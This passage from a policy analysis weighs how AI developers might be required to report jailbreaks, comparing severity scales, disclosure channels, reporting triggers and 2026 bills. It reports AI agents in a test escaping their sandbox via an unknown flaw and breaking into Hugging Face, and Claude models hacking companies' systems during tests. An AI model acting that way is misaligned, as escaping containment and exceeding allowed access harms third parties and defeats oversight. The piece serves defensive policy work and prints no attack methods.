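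Anthropic illustrates the scale with three hypothetical cases in which a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, the 2021 flaw in Log4j. Two are set in December 2021, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw then, so the jailbreak gets a serious rating. The third is set today, when every scanner detects Log4Shell. The model does exactly what it did before, but the capability gain is zero, so the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

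Rating a jailbreak by its capability gain is sensible for a company deciding how urgently to act, because a jailbreak that reveals only common knowledge is harmless. But the rating depends heavily on what the assessor treats as already available. On Anthropic's account, the finding that Amazon reported in June would score close to zero, because weaker models could find the same flaws. An official who feared that attackers could take the method further would have scored its capability gain higher.

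### The Frontier Model Forum's framework, CNAS's axes and CVSS

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released the first version of its own framework. Kumari, in *Explained*, says it aims to provide a common way to measure the severity of attempts to bypass AI models' cybersecurity safeguards. The ratings run from 0 to 3 and reflect capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to Ferreira (2026) in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. As on Anthropic's scale, the baseline for capability gain moves as attackers' ordinary tools improve. The Forum asked for comments by 21 December.

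The two industry schemes give capability gain different weight. Anthropic's scale adds it to three other scores, and it overrides them only when it is zero. In the Forum's framework, it sets both a minimum and a maximum for the rating.

On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak that gives attackers only slightly more than they already had could still reach a serious level if it scores high for being public, easy to use and effective on many tasks. The Forum's ceiling should prevent that. A secret, narrow jailbreak that lets a model do something no other tool can might get a low total on Anthropic's scale, and someone would have to use discretion to raise it. The Forum's floor should give it a high rating automatically. On this point, the Forum's approach is better for a legal rule because a developer would have less room to choose the rating.

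CNAS's four axes are for officials who have to respond to a jailbreak. Universality is lowest for a jailbreak that works on one prompt and highest for one that works across several subjects. Depth is greater if the jailbreak works in long autonomous tasks than if it works only in single exchanges. Unlocks measures how dangerous the released material is, and diffusion measures how many people can obtain or reproduce the method. CNAS doesn't assign numbers to the axes or say how to combine them, but it wants a stronger and faster response to riskier jailbreaks.

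It would be useful for a severity rating to include depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works on long tasks as well as single questions. UK AISI's jailbreak for Fable 5 worked within hours on single questions but not reliably on long tasks, and neither industry scheme has a separate measure for that difference. Depth matters most for hacking, where a model that carries out a whole attack by itself is much more dangerous than one that only answers questions. For advice about a weapon, a single exchange may be dangerous enough.

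| | Anthropic's scale | Forum's framework | CNAS's axes | CVSS base score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Jailbreaks for cyber misuse | Jailbreaks for cyber misuse | Jailbreaks on any subject | Flaws in software and hardware |
| Result | Level 0 to 4 | Rating 0 to 3 | No score | 0 to 10 |
| Effect of better tools for attackers | Rating falls | Rating falls | Danger probably falls, because "unlocks" is low for capabilities already available | None |
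| Status | Early draft | First version, open for comment | Proposal to the US government | In use since 2005 |

The CVSS base score, by contrast, describes the flaw itself. The assessor records, among other things, whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the attacker needs an account first, and how badly an attack would harm confidentiality, integrity and availability. A published formula converts the answers into a number. Log4Shell got the maximum of 10 in 2021 and still has it. The score doesn't fall once scanners can detect the flaw, because an unpatched system is still just as easy to break into.

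A fixed score is easier to write into a law, but CVSS alone has proved a poor guide to which flaws attackers will use. Anthropic tries to include the likelihood of an attack from the start, through the last two axes of its scale. That makes the scale more useful for deciding what to fix first but less useful for deciding what to report, because the likelihood can change overnight.

Other scores give weight to qualities that the industry schemes largely ignore. 0DIN, a programme that collects jailbreaks from researchers, scores them in its *Jailbreak Evaluation* with the formula 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F). V is the share of AI vendors affected, M the share of models, R the share of forbidden subjects to which a user can adapt the technique, and F the average fidelity of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on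 two of three subjects and has a fidelity of 80% scores 6.95.

0DIN's formula could help an authority decide which other companies to warn, because it includes V. But it's a poor measure of danger, because it has no term for whether the answers give anyone a new ability. A jailbreak that worked perfectly on every subject but on only one vendor's model out of ten would score 6.65, even if all the answers were in any library.

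### Whether a rating could start a legal duty

None of these schemes requires evidence that anyone has misused the jailbreak. In the opening example, the developer confirms the researcher's universal jailbreak on Tuesday and could start rating it that evening, without searching its logs or guessing at a stranger's intentions. A law could combine a discovery trigger with a severity threshold by requiring a report of any jailbreak rated above a certain level. The threshold would remove many of the trivial cases, but the existing scales would need changes before a law could rely on them.

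Anthropic's discoverability axis could delay the duty to report until a jailbreak is public. While the researcher keeps her method secret, its discoverability is zero, which lowers its total score. If someone posts the method online, discoverability rises to the maximum and the total may then pass the legal threshold. A legislator could avoid this by basing the threshold on capability gain and breadth alone and using the other two axes to decide how quickly the report is due.

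The moving baseline creates a different problem. Suppose the developer rates a jailbreak at the reportable level on Tuesday, and on Wednesday a rival releases a stronger model that does the same things without a jailbreak. The jailbreak no longer provides a capability gain, so the duty to report it may disappear too. A company that took a few weeks over its rating might no longer have anything to report. The law would have to fix the baseline at confirmation and forbid later reductions in the rating, much as Anthropic's floor prevents the assessor from going below the provisional level.

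A severity rating would also need a rule on whether other companies' jailbroken models count as tools already available to attackers. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 at about $58 each. If an attacker can already get certain help from a jailbroken Grok 4.5, another developer could argue that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing. By that reasoning, each company's weak safeguards would lower the ratings of the others' jailbreaks, and flaws that affect several companies would look less serious than flaws in one model. A fair baseline would include only what attackers can get without a jailbreak.

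Developers would also be rating the flaws in their own models. Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5. That statement doesn't rule out a high-severity jailbreak, and outsiders can't check whether either kind exists without knowing what the company's testers found. Software vendors also often score their own flaws under CVSS, but once a flaw is public, anyone can apply the formula and publish a different score. A jailbreak usually stays confidential, so only the finder and the developer can rate it.

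Developers have the strongest incentive to rate low on capability gain, because a zero there ends the assessment. An authority could check that rating only if the developer reported which weaker models it had tried, on which tasks, and with what results. The developer would then have to send some material even on jailbreaks it had rated harmless, perhaps as a short periodic list from which specialists could pick a few cases to retest. CAISI and UK AISI already test models for developers, so such checks would be feasible for a few dozen cases a year but not for hundreds.

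Both industry schemes cover only cyber misuse. The researcher's jailbreak gets help with both cyberattacks and biological weapons, but Anthropic's scale rates only the help with cyberattacks. The GAO scenarios that involved explosives would get no rating. Chemical and biological safeguards need at least as much scrutiny as cyber safeguards. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports Gray Swan's finding that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

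The scales would be difficult to extend to biology, where capability gain is much harder to measure. A tester can check within hours whether a weaker model can find the same software flaw, but nobody can safely test whether an answer would help someone make a weapon. Developers therefore rely on proxies and expert opinion, and may still be unsure. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, without safeguards, falls short of its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons, but said this was much less clear than for its earlier models. For these subjects, legislators might do better to drop capability gain and require a report of any universal jailbreak that unlocks detailed answers in a prohibited area.

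A threshold also doesn't merge duplicates. All 448 universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI found in Grok 4.5 might get similar ratings, since they unlock the same model's abilities over a similar range of requests. If those ratings were above the threshold, the developer would have to file 448 reports. The law would need a rule for grouping them, for example by treating all jailbreaks that one repair closes as a single flaw. The CVE catalogue uses a similar test, giving separate numbers to flaws that a vendor can fix independently. The test is less precise for jailbreaks, because a retrained classifier may stop most variants of several unrelated techniques without stopping every variant of any one technique.

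Finally, both industry schemes are drafts written by the companies that the law would bind. If a statute referred to whichever version was current, the Forum's members could shrink their own legal duty by revising a definition. A statute tied to the first version would avoid that, but it would keep any mistakes the Forum corrected after the comment period. An agency could instead write its own scale, borrowing from both drafts, and revise it as reports came in.

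## Would a duty to report discoveries discourage the search for flaws or expose them?

A severity threshold, no matter who sets it, applies only to jailbreaks the developer has already found or heard about. A duty to report that begins at discovery depends on what the developer knows, which it can partly control. A developer that would rather not report flaws can test less or leave outsiders' messages unread.

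### Why a developer might test less

Suppose the developer of the researcher's chatbot is considering another round of red-teaming, which costs $50,000 and has an even chance of finding a serious jailbreak. Fixing that jailbreak before anyone abuses it would save the company $200,000 in bad press and lost customers. The round is worth $100,000 on average, so the company goes ahead.

Suppose a law requires a report on every such find, and the company expects each report to cost it $120,000 in staff time, damaged reputation and exposure to lawsuits. A find is then worth $80,000 and the round only $40,000, which is less than the round costs. The company cancels the round, and if the jailbreak exists, it stays in the model.

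The figures are invented, but Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) make the same argument in words in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. They warn that a legal obligation to disclose the results of safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. They present this as a possibility and don't name a developer that has cut back on testing. The warning still deserves some weight, because they favour reporting and three of them worked at Google DeepMind or did the research there.

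By the same arithmetic, a duty to report would discourage testing most where the harm falls on people outside the company. If fixing the jailbreak were worth $1 million to the company, it would run the round with or without the duty. Companies already have reason to look for flaws that would embarrass them in public. But a jailbreak that helps a stranger plan an attack may cost the developer very little, because nobody may ever connect the attack to the model.

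A severity threshold makes a duty to report less likely to discourage the search for flaws, since a company doesn't have to report those below it. But it also gives the company a reason to stop investigating early. An engineer who has a jailbreak that works on three questions might prefer not to learn whether it works on 300.

### Lawsuits and unread reports

Outside reports create the same incentive, because a developer that hasn't read a report can say it wasn't aware of the flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that developers sometimes don't reply to researchers because they fear leaving written evidence for plaintiffs. They cite SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI, as evidence that developers worry about liability. OpenAI testified for the bill in April 2026 and retreated after a public backlash. Anthropic had lobbied against it from the start.

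The episode shows that a leading developer cared about being sued over a catastrophe. It doesn't show that any company ignored a jailbreak report for that reason, and an overworked safety team would also leave reports unanswered. Ignoring a report is also legally risky, because the researcher keeps a copy of her email and a victim's lawyer could use an unopened warning as evidence of carelessness.

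Compulsory reporting adds a dated record of the flaw in a government office. The Cyber Resilience Act partly deals with the legal risk this creates by providing that notification doesn't in itself increase the notifier's liability. Kolt and colleagues propose protecting AI developers from liability arising from their reports through safe harbours modelled on those in environmental and financial regulation.

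A narrow legal protection would bar plaintiffs from using the report itself but let them prove the same facts from other evidence, so reporting would add almost nothing to the company's legal risk. A broader rule that excused whatever a company had reported would let it escape responsibility for a dangerous product just by reporting the danger.

The protection must also be clear. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) covers a related problem, the reporting of dangerous AI abilities. Many of the experts interviewed for it complained that the definitions were too vague. Vague definitions can lead companies to report too much, because they fear punishment for leaving something out, or too little, because they fear that a report will fall outside the legal protection.

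### Rules that make looking worthwhile

In the example, a safe harbour that cut the cost of a report from $120,000 to $40,000 would make the test worth running again, because the round would be worth $80,000 on average. A legislator can also make skipping the test expensive. If that brought a $20,000 fine, the company would test and lose $10,000 instead.

A rule on minimum testing has to measure the quality of the tests, though. In FAR.AI's tests of Grok 4.5, expert-guided attacks found about six times as many universal jailbreaks as random attacks did, in half as many attempts. A developer that had to make a fixed number of attempts could meet the requirement with random attacks and find far fewer jailbreaks. O'Brien and colleagues want Congress to fund government evaluators who could test models or audit the companies' tests. When UK AISI finds a jailbreak, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, the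 developer cannot avoid learning of it and a public body already knows.

Kolt and colleagues suggest that auditors approved by regulators could help detect misreporting, and that penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting would push companies to set up proper procedures. An auditor could also compare a company's testing before and after the duty began, which would provide the evidence now missing on whether the duty discourages testing.

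Outside finders are the other check on deliberate ignorance. If the researcher can send her jailbreak to an authority as well as to the developer, the developer gains nothing by leaving her message unread. The law would have to protect her from punishment for good-faith testing and override any agreement that forbids her to tell the authority. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, trying to get harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, and the usual promises not to pursue security researchers may not apply because developers often exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes.

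A law could also settle whether an unopened email makes a developer aware of a flaw. It could require every large developer to publish an address for jailbreak reports and treat the developer as aware five working days after a report arrives there, whether or not anyone has read it. Some reports would be worthless, so the developer would need staff to sort them. The developer could close wrong or trivial reports with a short note instead of notifying the authority.

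An exploitation trigger also gives developers a reason not to look, because a developer that keeps or searches fewer logs finds fewer criminals and has to file fewer reports. Outside researchers can test a public chatbot even if its developer objects, but they can't search its logs. Trend Micro could document one criminal's use of a jailbroken Gemini because it had his session logs, which outsiders rarely get. Deliberate ignorance is therefore harder to expose under an exploitation trigger than under a discovery trigger, provided that outside finders can report freely.

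### What happens to outside finders now

They mostly can't. The table shows where an outsider could report a jailbreak in August 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, with additions from Anthropic's pages.

| Developer | Where an outsider can send a jailbreak | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons | A paid programme for people the company accepts, and a public form for universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Participants in the paid programme may not disclose even fixed jailbreaks without consent |
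| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | An unpaid programme open to anyone | No confidentiality agreement; finders may publish once they have coordinated the timing, and may tell other affected developers |
| OpenAI, weapons | A paid programme for people the company accepts | A confidentiality agreement covers prompts, answers, findings and communications |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form inside the product | No way to describe a method, and no promise of action |
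| Meta | No programme that accepts jailbreaks | None |
| SpaceXAI | A safety email address | The company's reward programme excludes problems with the model itself |

Providing an address for reports may not ensure that anyone reads them. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent a report to SpaceXAI at the address its reward programme gives for problems with its models, and received only an automated reply. The company may have read the report and acted without answering, and its side of the story isn't public. If the duty to report had begun at discovery, with no rule on unread messages, the authority would have had to prove that someone at the company had read the report.

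Anthropic's side is better documented. Its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), a help page dated March, links to a form for universal jailbreaks that draw out information related to biological threats. This corrects Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that a researcher who isn't in a paid programme has nowhere to disclose a weapons jailbreak safely to a developer. The page doesn't require an application or promise a reply or payment. A jailbreak that helps only with a chemical weapon wouldn't fit the page's wording.

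Anthropic's paid programme is also less limited than a short competition. The company describes it as ongoing and says that accepted participants can submit reports at any time and get free access to a version of the model for testing. Anthropic has also argued that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a finder might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that secrecy before a fix protects the public, since criminals could use a published jailbreak at once. They object that the agreements continue after the fix and cover far more than the dangerous text. In its reward programme for ordinary security flaws, however, Anthropic fully supports researchers' right to disclose publicly, subject to disclosure guidelines.

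A company could offer much the same terms for jailbreaks by keeping the prompts and harmful answers secret but letting the finder describe the problem in general terms after a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose this, with exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers. They also note that users of the forum Hacker News criticised the terms of OpenAI's reward programme for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, and that one said signing such an agreement was a lot to ask. These anonymous comments are weak evidence that skilled people are staying away, but no one has offered a better measure.

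Developers also grade the reports they accept, often by rules they don't publish. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers before release, yet he and Barton-Cooper report that companies dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee to act. Companies like to announce that their models withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason to give a successful attack a low grade. Gleave and Barton-Cooper want published grading rules and an appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to publish how often it did so. Both find jailbreaks professionally, so they have an interest in generous grades, but an independent appeal would restrain finders who exaggerate as well as companies that play findings down.

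### What an authority needs to know

Anything a developer reports can leak. The experts who signed the 2023 open letter feared a store of unpatched software flaws, and under China's rule such a store can end up within reach of intelligence services. A file of working jailbreaks would be worth stealing for the same reasons, and a thief could use them without writing any code. But an authority can do most of its useful work without the jailbreak itself.

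| Item in the report | What the authority can do with it | What a thief gains from it |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that a named model has a confirmed universal jailbreak, and the date | Open a case and set deadlines | Very little, since experts assume that every model can be jailbroken |
| The class of harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons | Choose the right specialists and consider who needs a warning | Little |
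| Severity, with the reasons for the score | Decide how urgent the case is | A hint about which model is worth attacking |
| State of the fix | Press for a faster fix or temporary limits on access | The same hint, until the fix is in place |
| General type of technique, and other models tried | Ask other developers to check their models | A useful lead |
| The prompt | Reproduce the jailbreak and test it on other models | A working tool |

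The developer could use Anthropic's draft severity scale to explain the score, since an assessor can rate a jailbreak on all four axes without quoting it. The developer would first report the discovery, the class of harm and the state of the fix, then send the score a few days later. This order would also address a fair objection from industry. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that deadlines which assume a finished analysis produce premature, unreliable reports or impose unrealistic burdens.

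Under CNAS's plan, agencies would reproduce reported jailbreaks and test them on other models. They would need the prompt for this, because a summary wouldn't be enough. The Fable 5 episode also supports sending the prompt, since officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and a summary from either would not have settled the dispute.

The authority could still reproduce a jailbreak without keeping it. Its specialists could run the jailbreak on the developer's test system or, in a few serious cases, receive a copy and delete it afterwards. Every other prompt would stay with the developer, which would have to preserve it in case the authority asked for it. The report could include a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the jailbreak's text, to stop a company from swapping a serious jailbreak for a mild one before an inspection. Anyone who later sees the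 text can check that it matches the code, but in practice nobody can work out a long text from the code alone.

Suppose an authority received 300 serious jailbreaks a year with their prompts, and developers took ten days on average to fix each one. If officials deleted each prompt once the fix was in place, they would hold about eight at any time, compared with 300 if they kept every prompt for a year. Most of the old prompts would no longer work as written, but a thief could use them to look for variants that the fixes had missed. Deletion would help much less for open-weight models, because a jailbreak continues to work on copies already downloaded.

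Governments can also limit which offices see a report. Under what Kolt and colleagues call differential disclosure, a developer might send details of dangerous abilities to only some agencies. Versions for other developers and outside experts would omit the company's name, though readers might guess it from the tests described.

### When one jailbreak works on several models

Early sharing is most valuable when several companies have the same weakness. Suppose the researcher's jailbreak works on four developers' models, and each developer needs three days to fix it after learning of it. She tells only one, and the other three take 60 days to discover the problem. The first model is open to the jailbreak for three days and the others for 63 days each, a total of 192 days of exposure. If the first developer reports at once and the authority warns the others a day later, the total falls to 15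 days.

Sharing also puts the method in more hands. Assuming each day of exposure is equally dangerous, sharing would do more harm than good only if it made criminal use on any given day about 13 times as likely. One of three security teams could leak the method within four days, but a leak would have to be very likely to outweigh the benefit of sharing. Telling a company early gives little protection if it can't fix the jailbreak quickly, although the company could still limit access or watch its logs for the method.

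The other developers need more detail than the authority does, because a company usually has to see examples before it can train a classifier to block them. The authority could put the companies in touch and let the first one send the prompt directly to the others. The authority would then learn which models were affected without holding the method.

Finders can do some of this work themselves, but the terms they sign may limit them. In its policy for security flaws, Anthropic asks anyone who finds a vulnerability that affects several AI services to report it separately to each organisation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether the confidentiality terms of the paid jailbreak programmes allow this. Jailbreaks that work on several companies' models are the most urgent to share, but these programmes may let a finder tell only one of the companies.

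The main channel for companies to share such findings with each other is the Frontier Model Forum. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws (including jailbreaks), threats and dangerous abilities. Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security, such as improving safeguards. By May 2026 six companies were taking part: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI was not among them, although FAR.AI found more universal jailbreaks in SpaceXAI's model than in any other it tested. The Forum plans to include other frontier companies.

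Outsiders cannot tell how much the members share. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades developers' safety practices, found the details of the agreement's use unclear. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and that this had supported their safety work, but it gave no numbers. The Forum's May brief likewise claims concrete improvements without listing any. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked for public figures on how much the members use the channel. Publishing a yearly count of the jailbreaks shared, and of the models fixed as a result, would reveal no methods.

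The Frontier Model Forum also argues that reporting duties could damage this exchange, because companies "will rationally limit what they share" if taking part exposes them to a duty to report. The Forum's members would be the ones reporting, so they have an interest in a narrow duty, but a discovery trigger would still create this incentive. If OpenAI circulated 50 jailbreaks and Google found that ten worked on Gemini, Google would have confirmed ten flaws and might have to file ten reports, which it could have avoided by not running the tests.

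A narrow exemption would deal with this better than dropping the duty. If the company that first confirmed a jailbreak had reported it, the others could add their models to the same report in a line or two. Companies that fixed their models within a few days could be spared further questions. The Forum would prefer to leave near misses and other early warning signs to voluntary sharing. Voluntary sharing suits minor jailbreaks, but reporting a serious one that affects several companies shouldn't depend on whether they all belong to the same voluntary group.

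Kolt and colleagues propose that only developers that contribute information should receive it. That rule gives companies a good reason to join a sharing arrangement, but applying it to urgent warnings would be a mistake. It would leave a non-member's model open to a jailbreak that every member had fixed, and the people at risk from that model didn't choose to stay out.

*FLARE-AI* offers finders a way to report flaws that doesn't require membership. Its team surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and found that only three accept anonymous reports and eight coordinate with other organisations. Many AI researchers the team spoke to didn't know which channels existed. The FLARE-AI form has six required fields, compared with 13 on CERT/CC's. Finders can send one report to several developers, coordinators and incident databases, or download it and send it themselves.

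FLARE-AI also sends reports directly into CERT/CC's coordination process, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who describe the project as early-stage and dependent on developers' cooperation. Two CERT staff members helped write the paper, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took part in designing FLARE-AI. No figures on its use appear to be public, so its effect on repairs is unknown. If the duty to report begins at discovery, FLARE-AI's greatest value may be the date on each report. A developer can't claim in court that it first heard of a jailbreak months later if CERT/CC holds a dated copy of the researcher's report.

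## Which trigger would have caught which known cases?

A dated copy of the researcher's report can prove when a developer heard of a jailbreak, but a law still has to define what the developer must do from that date. The table lists five possible rules. A jailbreak counts as confirmed once the developer's staff have reproduced it, and every deadline falls three days after the event that starts the duty.

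| Trigger | The duty starts when | What the developer owes |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | The developer is reasonably certain that a malicious actor used a jailbreak to get help the safeguards should have withheld | Full report |
| Discovery | The developer confirms any jailbreak, however minor | Full report |
| Severity | The developer confirms a jailbreak above a fixed bar in a catastrophic domain | Full report |
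| Overdue fix | A jailbreak above the same bar still works 14 days after the developer confirmed it | Full report |
| Two-step | The developer confirms any jailbreak, and later becomes reasonably certain of malicious use | Short confidential notice on confirmation, full report on malicious use |

The catastrophic domains are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks that could cause mass harm. For weapons, any universal jailbreak that draws out detailed answers is above the threshold. For cyberattacks, the jailbreak must also give attackers substantial help that they can't get from any model or tool without a jailbreak. The 14 days are only an example.

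A full report lets the authority reproduce the jailbreak, while a short notice gives only the model, the date, the type of harm and the status of the fix.

### Six cases under five rules

The next table assumes that nobody misused a jailbreak unless there is published evidence of misuse. It also treats an unread report to a developer as confirmed five working days after it arrives. The jailbreak posted on X is a typical case, based on Barton-Cooper and Gleave's statement that many jailbreakers publish their findings there. They don't describe a particular launch, so the row assumes that the developer confirms the method on the day of the post and blocks it five days later. A dagger (†) marks a judgement made where the facts are disputed or not public.

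| Case | Exploitation | Discovery | Severity | Overdue fix | Two-step | What an authority could have done with a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, April 2026 | No report | 3 days after OpenAI confirmed it | Same date† | Only if it still worked after 14 days† | Notice 3 days after confirmation; no full report | Try the method on other companies' models |
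| Amazon's finding in Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | No report | 15 June† | No report on Anthropic's rating; 15 June on the officials' view† | No report, because the model was offline† | Notice on 15 June†; no full report | Give weaker models the same tasks and compare |
| Report to xAI, October 2025 | No report | 10 days after the email† | 10 days after the email† | 24 days after the email, if still unfixed† | Notice 10 days after the email†; no full report | Ask what the company had done, reproduce the jailbreak, press for a fix |
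| Jailbreak posted on X soon after a launch | When logs show a malicious user, if they ever do† | 3 days after the post | 3 days after the post, if above the bar† | No report | Notice 3 days after the post; full report if logs show a malicious user† | Warn other developers, ask for a search of the logs |
| Chinese espionage campaign, September 2025 | Late September† | Late September or earlier† | Late September or earlier† | October, if the method still worked† | Notice and full report by late September† | Help warn about 30 targets and trace the group |
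| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | No report | No report | No report | No report | No report | Nothing, because no report is due |

### What each rule misses

Under an exploitation trigger, only the espionage campaign would clearly have led to a report, though the posted jailbreak might have too. Six cases are too few to estimate a rate, and exploited jailbreaks are probably under-represented among them, because most of the cases are public only because researchers or companies chose to discuss them, which criminals seldom do.

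The report to xAI, now SpaceXAI, is the most worrying of the missed cases, because it included evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. The other four rules would miss it too if the law recognised only jailbreaks that the developer's staff had reproduced, since a company can't reproduce a jailbreak from a report it hasn't opened. The table's dates depend on the rule about unread reports, which allows seven calendar days before the three-day deadline starts. A severity trigger needs a further presumption, because a company can't rate a jailbreak it hasn't read about. The law could presume the jailbreak is as serious as the finder claims until the developer shows otherwise.

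A discovery trigger would have caught Amazon's finding, but too late to affect the outcome. If Anthropic confirmed the method on 12 June, the day it first described the finding publicly, its report would have been due three days after the Commerce Department's order. Even a 24-hour deadline would have expired after the order. Under a severity trigger, whether a report was due would have depended on the dispute between Anthropic and the officials.

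The overdue-fix trigger encourages quick repairs and produces few reports. If developers confirmed 300 serious jailbreaks a year and fixed 95% of them within 14 days, an authority would receive 15 reports. But this trigger fails when one jailbreak works on several companies' models. In the earlier example of four models with the same weakness, each developer fixes its model within three days of learning of the jailbreak, so nobody has to report the 192 days of exposure. A legislator could require an immediate report whenever a jailbreak also works on another company's model. The developer would then have to test the jailbreak on its rivals' models, which the rivals' usage policies may forbid.

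The law would also have to define a fix. If blocking the reported text were enough, a developer could stop the 14-day clock in an afternoon and leave every variant working. If the developer had to block every variant, the jailbreak would never count as fixed. An independent tester could instead try a fixed number of variants that the developer hadn't seen.

Under the two-step trigger, the first step takes the authority little time. If an official spent ten minutes recording each notice, the 697 universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI found would take about 116 hours, compared with 697 working days at one full assessment a day. The second step is much weaker because it requires proof of malice, which is rarely found in logs when someone only asks for advice. In the xAI case, the authority would have held a notice that a model helped with chemical weapons, with no right to learn more until somebody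 misused the model. Such a law would need to let the authority demand a full report on any notice that alarmed it.

All three rules that start at confirmation are slow for a jailbreak posted on X. Criminals can copy the method within minutes, so the Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour deadline would suit this case better than a three-day one. Officials can read X themselves, so they would mainly learn from a notice that the method works and how far along the developer's fix is.

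### A breach without a jailbreak

The Hugging Face row is empty because OpenAI had switched off the classifiers before the test. Nobody got past a working safeguard, so there was no jailbreak to confirm, rate or fix. The agents did exploit an unknown software flaw to leave their sandbox, but an exploitation trigger for software would still apply only if a malicious actor had exploited the flaw.

A law would need a separate reporting duty based on what the model did. Two bills in Congress contain one. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July, would require developers to report "loss of control" of a model even if nobody is hurt. They would have 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that the incident occurred. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 23 July.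 The bill doesn't define loss of control, and OpenAI might have argued that its agents were never fully out of its control because it could stop the test. That argument would have been weak once the agents had reached the internet and broken into another company.

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House in June, gives developers seven days to report, so the deadline would have been 27 July. It covers models that try to gain unauthorised access to systems. It exempts behaviour that appears only in an evaluation designed to elicit it, but OpenAI was testing hacking skill inside a sandbox, not whether its agents would escape and attack a real company.

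Other developers could have used such a report to check their own tests. CNA's September 2026 explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* notes that Anthropic has also reported that Claude models hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Fast reporting may matter less for these incidents than for a dangerous jailbreak. Arnold and Llerena think many events like the Hugging Face breach could have more relaxed deadlines.

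### Who would receive the reports

The Fable 5 episode showed that an early report is of limited use if nobody is ready to test it. CNAS wants the NSA and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to run a standing process for jailbreaks. They would reproduce, test and rate each new jailbreak, coordinate the government's information and decide when publication was safe. They would also meet developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders had the advantage.

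Under the CNAS plan, the rating would determine the response. A minor jailbreak might require closing one gap. For worse ones, the options are to rework the safeguards, allow access only to users who have verified their identity, or end public access. If a jailbreak gave many people new hacking skills, the government could also help likely targets strengthen their systems.

CNAS doesn't say who would have to report jailbreaks or when, so its process could work with any of the five triggers or with voluntary reports alone. Its choice of the NSA to receive the reports is harder to defend, because the agency gathers foreign intelligence and the plan sets no limit on how it could use the jailbreaks.

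Barton-Cooper and Gleave would give the work to an independent clearinghouse, modelled on CERT/CC. It would accept jailbreaks year-round from users and outside researchers whose identities it had checked. It would grade each one against a standard written with all the leading developers, and ask outside specialists to validate the most serious results. It would then tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo that allowed reasonable time for repairs. After the embargo, the finder could publish with credit and collect a developer-funded reward. The clearinghouse would publish the number and severity of each model's jailbreaks and how long the fixes took.

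In the xAI case, this plan would probably have worked better than any duty on developers. Barton-Cooper could have sent his jailbreak to the clearinghouse, which would have told the company and the government without waiting for a reply to his email. The clearinghouse could also make an overdue-fix trigger workable, because it would record when each developer received a jailbreak and could check the fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that it could be the basis for compulsory deadlines for fixes.

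The plan also has weaknesses. A company could refuse to take part, just as SpaceXAI has so far stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement. Developers would pay the rewards and help write the grading standard, so the clearinghouse would need other income and a board they didn't control. It would also hold working jailbreaks for many models, so secure storage and early deletion would be as important for this private body as for a government office.

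### The bills of 2026

As of September 2026, according to CNA, no American law generally required companies to disclose dangerous AI behaviour when they discovered it. Moran sponsored the AI Incident Reporting Act to change that, and his bill comes closest to a discovery trigger. The duty would start when a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that a reportable event has occurred. Reportable events include capabilities that could substantially help people attack critical infrastructure or make chemical or biological weapons, even if no one has used those capabilities.

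It is less clear that Moran's bill covers a jailbreak. A developer might report a model's dangerous capability once, before release, and argue that a later jailbreak revealed nothing new about it. But the bill requires developers to supplement their reports when important new information appears, and each report must include any known safeguard failure. It would be hard to dismiss a jailbreak as unimportant if it gave the public access to a capability the safeguards had contained.

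The bill's near-miss clause might also cover the researcher's jailbreak. It applies to harm that was reasonably likely and was avoided only because of something other than the developer's safeguards, such as a user's lack of bad intent. The jailbreak fits quite well, since the model gave dangerous help to someone who happened to mean no harm. But the developer could argue that harm wasn't reasonably likely while only the researcher knew the method. On that reading, the clause would cover a jailbreak posted on X more readily than a secret one.

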